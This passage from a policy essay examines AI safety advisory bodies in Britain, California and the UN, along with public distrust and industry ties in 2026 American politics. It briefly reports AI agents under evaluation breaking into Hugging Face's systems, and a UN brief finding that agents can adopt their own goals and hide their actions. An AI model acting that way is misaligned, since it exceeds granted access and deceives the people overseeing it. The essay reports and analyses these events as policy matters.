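The institute also has close ties to the prime minister's office and the security services. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. According to Transformer, the institute has more influence across government than the American center does, because it works with other agencies and contributes to regulation. Its influence on companies is easier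 to see, although some of the evidence that they fix the problems it finds comes from its own staff.

Critics fear that such ties will make the American center more secretive, but the British institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it. No other government body outside the United States had access to the model. British ministers may find it easier to allow such reports because most leading models are American, so a bad result rarely embarrasses a British company.

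The institute has said that its tests cannot currently certify a system as safe (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*). This caution should protect its reputation if a model it tested later causes harm. But a minister who wants to know whether to worry about a new model may find the answer unsatisfying. This is the conflict between neutrality and usefulness that Pamuk describes.

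The institute has done better than James and colleagues' study of British agencies would suggest for a well-known body created by an earlier government. However, Conservative and Labour ministers wanted much the same thing from it, and it has not yet served a populist government. Leung's access to the prime minister would matter little under a successor who distrusted her.

### Four advisers to a governor

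On September 23, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, named four experts to advise on an executive order about frontier AI. *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) lists them as Jason Goldman, formerly of Google, Twitter and the White House; Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment at Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the American AI Safety Institute.

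They are to help the state develop recommendations on several proposals. One would place independent inspectors inside AI companies to check their safety claims. Another would require developers to build an emergency shutoff, or "kill switch", for frontier models. The state also wants to update its definition of a critical safety incident to cover loss of control over an AI system. The state cites an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

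All four advisers praised the order's aims in the announcement. Crawford and Sobel would expect advice to work well between people whose aims are so close, and Koppl and colleagues would say that Newsom had picked a like-minded board. Both could be right, because the advisers may tell Newsom frankly that a kill switch would be hard to build, but if they endorse one, sceptics will learn little from the endorsement.

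Newsom also used the announcement to accuse President Trump of ignoring his responsibility to protect Americans. Three of the four advisers had worked for federal bodies under Democratic presidents, so Republicans could easily dismiss the group as partisan. A more pressing problem is that Newsom's last term ends in January 2027. After that, his successor will decide what to do with any recommendations Newsom has not acted on.

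### The International AI Safety Report

An adviser to many governments is less vulnerable when one leader leaves office. The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a summit it hosted in 2023, and chose Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), 96 experts wrote the edition published in early 2025, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

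The Report summarises existing research and identifies where experts already agree, but does not try to build agreement on the rest. On loss of control, for example, Scholefield and colleagues cite the Report for some experts' view that AI could lead to the "marginalisation or extinction of humanity", while others disagree about how likely such a disaster is or how soon it could happen. Bommasani calls the Report the best summary of evidence available for AI policy and thinks a separate process should build consensus, because writing the Report already took more than a hundred people many months.

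The Report depends heavily on its writers' judgment. They may use research that has not been peer reviewed, and they choose sources for their originality, impact and openness about methods, limitations and opposing views. The chair had authority over the Report's scope and choice of writers, so his other commitments are a fair subject for scrutiny.

*One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) describes how many advisory positions Bengio holds. He co-chairs the UN's AI panel, sits on the European Union's scientific panel on AI, and chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute. In April 2025 the British government announced that it would give Mila, the research institute he founded, a £720,000 contract to support the Report, without inviting other bids. Bengio also joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute. The fund later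 awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit he founded, for a project he leads.

In answer to questions in the House of Lords, ministers said that the advisory board has no role in choosing who gets grants, and that the LawZero money goes to the organisation rather than to Bengio personally. Officials assessed conflicts of interest before awarding the Mila contract, but ministers did not agree to publish the assessment. They did not answer a question about what interests the board's members had declared and whether any had stepped aside from decisions.

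Kahl complains that each institution checks its own decision and nobody has shown how Bengio's roles fit together. He does not accuse Bengio of wrongdoing, and there were practical reasons for the contract, since the Report needed staff who answered to its chair. These roles also carry a political risk, because critics who persuade the public that Bengio is biased would damage several advisory bodies at once. His many appointments may also look like independent judgments that he is the best person available, when earlier appointments may have partly influenced later ones.

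### Independence from whom

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. Its 40 members must report every year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and can publish briefs on urgent subjects between reports. The UN's *FAQ* says the panel cannot set rules or prescribe policy. The secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed the members from more than 2,600 applicants, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

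Countries disagreed about how independent of governments the panel should be. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any arrangement that might let governments influence the panel. A country with few AI researchers could reasonably worry that even an independent panel would reflect the priorities of the countries where most of them work.

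They agreed more readily that technology companies should not influence the panel. Even so, four members have their main jobs at American technology firms, which the UN's *Panel Members* lists as Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Some other members are close to governments. Andrei Neznamov, for example, is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian state-controlled bank, and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. All 40 members serve in a personal capacity, but those who work for AI companies still depend on them for their jobs, which may make it harder to criticise such companies.

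Governments also wanted to protect the panel from the UN itself, whose agencies compete for money and responsibilities. Oweke writes that governments were unwilling to let the UN's digital technology office run the secretariat. That office now coordinates it, with staff from two other UN agencies, but the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. The panel's funding was also uncertain. When Guterres presented the 40 names at a press conference, a journalist asked how an organisation short of funds would support the panel. He replied that he had no doubt about finding the money, according to a UN transcript.

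### The panel's first report and its critics

The panel released a preliminary report on July 1, 2026, warning that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The UN expects the first comprehensive report in 2027 (UN, 2026). A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not established its independence. They do not oppose having a panel, since Dignum belonged to the UN body that recommended creating one.

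They complained that the panel named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from technology, but did not give amounts or conditions. The panel also published no declarations of members' interests. Members must disclose their interests to the UN, and Kahl reports that the UN assessed these before nominating anyone and agreed on remedies, including recusal, where necessary. That is better than no process, but outsiders cannot judge a conflict that only the UN knows about. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

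Tucker and colleagues also objected that the report presented a broad consensus and noted only that "no member endorses every point". A government reading it could not tell which points members disputed or why. They added that the report warned about companies testing their own products but relied heavily on evidence from those companies. It also gave more attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems, an emphasis that matches the research interests of some prominent members. Tucker and colleagues wanted the panel to explain how it had chosen its priorities, though they did not doubt these members' integrity.

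Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, accused the panel of defining AI in a way that left out the people who design and train it. The panel's report attributed harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, so it had not ignored human responsibility altogether. But the objection shows that critics can see an attempt at neutral wording as political.

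On September 21 the panel published its first brief, on the Hugging Face incident. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief's two main conclusions were that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. The brief did not predict a severe loss of control, but warned against assuming that people would stay in control just because the outcome was uncertain.

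Several members warned against apocalyptic language the same day. A former Anthropic employee had recently claimed that people who build AI think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, in The Straits Times, reports that Joëlle Barral, the panel member from Google DeepMind, responded that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Her employer benefits when people are less afraid, so a listener who distrusts AI companies might discount this. Bengio and Ressa, who don't work for an AI company, made a similar argument. Bengio said the problem with shouting is that other people can shout too, and he wanted a rational discussion that included the severity of the risks.

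Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties do not show that anyone changed a finding, and the brief on Hugging Face was unfavourable to OpenAI. Still, the UN had described the panel as "fully independent", and readers learned about the ties from a newspaper. Published declarations of interest would have let the panel explain the ties first.

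### Copying the climate panel

People who design international AI bodies often take the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as their model. United Nations University (2025) notes that people often compare the UN's AI panel with the IPCC, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls the IPCC a blueprint for AI governance. The comparison can mislead, because governments approve part of the IPCC's reports line by line. This is the IPCC's most distinctive feature, and the AI panel lacks it.

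Scientists spend years assessing published research and writing a long IPCC report. They also draft a summary for policymakers, typically about 40 pages, and governments comment on it. Government delegates and authors then meet to agree on the final wording. IPCC's *Preparing Reports* defines "approval" as detailed discussion and agreement on every line, which is required for the summary but not for the whole report. An author's account in ECO Magazine describes going through every word with delegates from 195 governments for five days, and often a sixth. When delegates object to a sentence, authors can offer different wording that is still consistent with the full report. According to IPCC (2024), the full panel cannot change a summary after the working group responsible for the report has approved it.

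| | IPCC | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| Main report | Every five to seven years | Every year |
| Choosing experts | Governments and organisations nominate them, and a bureau of experts selects | People apply, the secretary-general proposes a list, and the General Assembly appoints |
| Approving the text | Governments agree on every line of the summary | The UN does not review or approve findings |
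| Disagreement among experts | Standard terms for uncertainty, alternative interpretations and recorded dissent | A note that "no member endorses every point" |
| Members' interests | Confidential declarations that a standing committee reviews | Declarations to the UN, with none in the July report |

Governments are more likely to accept a report's findings when they have approved the text line by line. In *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck and Hulme (2022) describe government endorsement as a key element of the IPCC's perceived success, because it makes member states active participants. *How IPCC Science-Policy Interactions Shape Its Policymaker Summaries* finds that approval gives scientists and governments joint ownership of the results. *The Politics of Approval* traces sentences from the summaries into ministers' speeches and climate negotiations. A minister cannot easily dismiss such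 a sentence as the opinion of unelected experts, because her own government agreed to it.

This works less well when the government changes. American delegates had helped approve IPCC summaries for decades, but in January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC. A populist can say that the officials who approved the earlier summaries belonged to the same elite as the scientists. The AI panel had no members yet when Trump spoke at the UN in September 2025, but Bommasani thought his remarks might jeopardize its role too.

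Approval also makes reports less candid. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes how Finland tried to have fossil fuels named in a recent summary as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected, and the line did not appear. Scientists can still use the full report to explain the role of fossil fuels, but far fewer politicians read it.

Governments with large AI industries would have similar reasons to object to a summary about AI. The United States and China might both resist a sentence saying that current training methods can produce agents that hide what they are doing. Jackson, Raman and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which describes an IPCC-style body as appealing but exposed to political pressure.

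Speed may be an even bigger problem. The IPCC takes six or seven years to complete an assessment cycle, partly because governments and outside experts review several drafts. Oweke adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. An AI report that took as long would describe models no longer in use. The AI panel published its brief on Hugging Face within months of the incident, though Oweke notes that its briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

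Governments can be involved without having a veto over individual sentences in a report. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a council of 40 states alongside a committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government. The UN adopted neither the council, which would have given developing countries more of the role they wanted, nor the rule on ties, which would have excluded the four company employees.

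The AI panel could also adopt the IPCC's methods for expressing uncertainty and recording dissent. These methods don't require government approval and would answer one of Tucker and colleagues' main complaints. If governments insisted on approving something, they could negotiate a short summary every few years while the experts kept full control of the annual reports and briefs. Readers could then compare the summary with what the experts had already published to see what the governments had taken out.

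## Where public anger about AI is directed and how it affects safety advisers

Populists usually attack experts as members of the elite, but in 2026 Americans directed much of their anger about AI at the companies that build it. This anger could help safety experts, because voters who distrust the companies want someone else to check the companies' work. It could also hurt safety experts, because many of them have worked for these companies or taken money from the companies' investors.

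### Safety warnings as a pretext

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon agreed. Amodei wanted AI companies to give outside evaluators desks and laptops in their offices, and he suggested METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, replied the next day in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints.

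Sacks argued that OpenAI and Anthropic have a "duopoly" on the most capable models and can slow down whenever they like. He said they have selfish reasons to be careful, since customers dislike unpredictable models and a company could owe huge damages if its model enabled a cyberattack. If they still insist on a government approval process, he concluded, they want "regulatory capture", in which an industry controls the officials meant to regulate it. He told them to stop pretending that METR was independent when it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". In July he had said that a push to restrict Chinese models mainly served the same two companies, according to Straight Arrow News.

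The Townhall opinion article *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that safety rules could protect large companies, because they can afford the fixed cost of an audit more easily than startups can. It cites the Civil Aeronautics Board as a precedent, which regulated American airlines for 40 years without approving a new major one. It also predicts that a new AI agency would take its expert advisers from nonprofits that Anthropic's investors fund.

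In posts on September 14, Trump described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China, and compared fears of an AI takeover to climate change, which he also calls a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). A government run on that principle would have no use for safety advisers. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, thinks the safety movement has given Trump a familiar opponent, "an elite 'expert' class telling him no".

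But Trump and Sacks contradict each other. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, while Sacks thinks they want regulation because it would protect them. Trump also boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which suggests he thinks some of the danger is real.

Sacks's argument has a gap too. He accused the two companies of wanting to form a cartel, but in the same post he advised them to agree with each other not to build superintelligence. The second Townhall article acknowledges that competitors who discuss how fast to move have an antitrust problem unless the government is involved. The companies therefore had a legal reason to ask for the government's help, whatever else they wanted. Liability also applies only after harm has occurred, so it is a poor answer to a warning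 about human extinction.

The worry about capture is still reasonable, and people who want regulation share it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for opposing regulation but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In Verasight's July poll of 1,690 adults, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43 percent thought rules drafted by the industry would mainly benefit the companies, and only 9 percent thought they would mainly protect the public.

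### Companies as the elite

Other populists see technology companies as the elite. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that investment in AI is about "hoarding power for the few" by controlling information and infrastructure and supporting friendly politicians. It wants people who work on AI to make the issue more relevant to movements for "economic populism". Representative Greg Casar, who leads the House progressives, said after the November elections that Democrats must protect Americans from "AI billionaires" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*).

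Some conservatives agree. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) quotes Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, who called Sacks, Trump's main AI adviser, "a representative of Big Tech" whose interests clash with those of Trump's voters. Sacks himself accuses safety experts of serving companies. Salon's *Hoax* (2026) reports that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon joined forces at an event for human-controlled AI in September 2026.

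On this view, a few companies gain from AI while ordinary people bear the costs and risks. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, who can picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. He doesn't think he can do anything to control it.

Voters could do something about data centers, the large buildings full of computers that AI needs. In November 2026, 43 cities voted to restrict them, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cautions that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that some banned data centers while others only changed zoning or approval rules. Cato favours free markets and thinks national bans would hurt innovation,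 but its point about Ohio is fair. A town's vote against a data center also doesn't show who its residents think should test AI models, since they may object only to the building.

Safety experts can benefit from this anger even if they have no part in it. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia accused technology billionaires of building bunkers for themselves while warning that their own products could cause human extinction. He used the warning as evidence against the companies, whereas Trump had treated it as a hoax. But people could easily use the same argument against the experts. AI Now also complains that AI expertise "largely circulates in elite and urban corridors", and most of the people who advise governments on AI safety fit that description.

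### Whom Americans trust

Polls show strong support for outside checks on AI companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 86 percent of Americans supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Verasight found that 89 percent wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and that 80 percent wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky one.

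Americans are much less sure whom they trust to do this. For *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults how much confidence they had in the government to regulate AI effectively and in companies to develop and use it responsibly. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) gives the overall figures. Fathom (2025), an advocacy group, asked how much people trusted several groups to govern AI.

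| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Leaders of AI companies | 24% had a lot of trust or some; 74% had not so much or none |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Companies' ability to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% had little or no confidence |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | The government's ability to regulate AI effectively | 67% had little or no confidence |
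| Fathom, 2025 | Who should be trusted to govern AI | 56% trusted independent experts, 50% technology companies and 35% the federal government |

Measured trust depends heavily on how the poll question is worded. Half of Fathom's respondents trusted technology companies, but only a quarter of Quinnipiac's trusted the leaders of AI companies. People may like a company's products but dislike its leaders. Timing may also have contributed to the gap, because Quinnipiac ran its poll after a summer of AI hacking incidents. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, asked in a poll who should determine how advanced AI develops. Respondents favoured international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations over the companies.

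Independent experts do well in these polls, but the two polls that compare them directly with companies come from groups that want to change how AI is governed. The questions also don't define "independent". Someone who trusts independent experts in general might trust one less after learning that they used to work at OpenAI.

In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, Republicans and Democrats rated AI's risk to society similarly but differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Forty-seven percent of Republicans and 49 percent of Democrats put the risk in the top two of five categories (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

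Eom and colleagues also grouped people by their general regard for science. Those with low regard were slightly more likely than those with high regard to see AI as a serious risk to society (53 percent against 48 percent), and much less likely to support AI research (50 percent against 75 percent). So people who distrust scientists may still take warnings about AI seriously. They may also see the scientists who build AI as part of the problem, which would make it hard for a former AI researcher to reassure them.

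Party differences may be growing. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, about three-quarters of Democrats but half of Republicans said that AI was developing too fast. Eom and colleagues asked about risk instead, so comparing the two polls cannot establish a trend. However, Axios (2026) found that the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of OpenAI's reputation grew from 1 point in 2024 to 12 in May 2026, with Republicans more favourable. Cologna and colleagues suggest that voters take their views of scientists from party leaders. Voters could be doing the same with AI, since Trump has embraced the industry.

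Views of government also seem to depend on who runs it. Pew found that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, reversing the earlier pattern. A testing body inside the executive branch may therefore gain one party's trust and lose the other's whenever the presidency changes party, even if its staff and methods stay the same.

The public's priorities also differ from those of some experts. Quinnipiac found that 52 percent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. But about eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share wanted it to protect workers. Safety testers can advise on keeping AI under human control but have little to offer on protecting workers.

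### AI in the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and many of them had campaigned against technology companies. Miller and colleagues describe the result as a repudiation of Silicon Valley's biggest donors. Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race.

It is harder to show that AI caused any of this. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not seem to decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. However, in exit polling reported in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers crucial or a major factor. But voters can call several issues a major factor, and the question combined two subjects. A Republican consultant quoted in *Big Tech goes down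 with GOP* (McHugh, Sutton and colleagues) named the Iran war and its effects at home as the top factors. Democrats who attacked technology companies won in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere, so their success is weak evidence that the attacks worked.

Two campaign groups fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules. It spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races not yet called when NDTV Profit reported the results. Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future's higher win rate is misleading because it backed many candidates in safe seats and lost most of its competitive races. Several Republicans backed by Public First lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked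 committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

The groups' most expensive direct fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, and Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million to help him. The victory hurt Leading the Future's funding, because OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million gift to the group. By mid-October it had reported no new donations for a whole quarter, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

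The new Congress may create more work for safety experts. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants NIST to write enforceable standards and independent auditors to check models before release. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them until January 2029 (National Law Review, *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, 2026).

Public First's success also gives critics a new argument. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, part of the same campaign, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* That equals almost two-thirds of what Public First spent on the elections. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action, a group that wants less money in politics, told the magazine that he would prefer neither group to exist but was glad that some of the money favoured regulation. Voters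 who distrust AI companies might not distinguish between money that favours regulation and other AI money.

### Experts with ties to the industry

Sacks's complaint about METR applies to much of the field. Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, gives through a fund that supports AI safety groups. Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor, has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy, according to the Townhall article on regulatory capture. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, reports that Anthropic hired Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the government's AI Safety Institute. The White House removed one of her successors, Collin Burns, because he had come to the government from Anthropic. Critics of the UN's AI panel have raised similar concerns about its members and funders.

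These ties may soon strengthen. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, and many of its employees had already said they would give away billions. Transformer reported in March that much of this money could go to nonprofits aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded AI safety research.

The critics disagree about how the ties bias an expert's judgment. Someone who fears the industry would expect a former Anthropic employee to be too lenient with Anthropic. Sacks would expect the same person to exaggerate the danger so that the government imposes rules that favour Anthropic. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener knows which way the expert leans and can allow for it. Here the critics suspect opposite biases, so an expert who reports a serious danger confirms the suspicions of critics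 like Sacks, while one who reports that a model is safe confirms those of people who fear the industry.

The usual reply is that the necessary knowledge exists mostly inside the companies, because they train the most capable models and test them for months before anyone else can use them. Sacks conceded this when he wrote to Amodei and Altman, "I don't see what you see in the lab." Amodei's plan to put evaluators in company offices is meant to solve this problem. The shortage of outside knowledge also makes it hard to hire testers who have never worked for an AI company.

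Critics can also use an expert's inexperience against them. Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher whose warning about AI drew 165 million views in September, had worked at the company for no more than four months, and the Townhall article lists this among reasons for suspicion. If he had stayed for four years, he would have known more about the company but also had stronger ties to it.

The reply is convincing about past jobs but much less convincing about financial ties. An expert needs to have seen how a company trains its models, but doesn't need to keep its shares or depend on its investors for a salary. Outsiders can also study some powerful models without anyone's permission, because companies such as Z.ai let people download them. The best American models can't be downloaded, so the argument for inside knowledge is strongest for the models that worry people most.

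Whether more independent testing would satisfy critics depends on the remedy they want. People who told Verasight that they wanted independent review should be satisfied by testers who disclose their interests, sell their shares and take no money from the companies or their investors. Sacks wanted the companies to slow down by themselves and rely on liability law, and he asked for none of these measures, so a more independent METR would not have met his objection.

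Public money would reduce the dependence on donors, but the United States provides little of it. Congress gives the government's testing center $10 million a year, about 1% of the total that Moskovitz alone has already given to AI safety advocacy.
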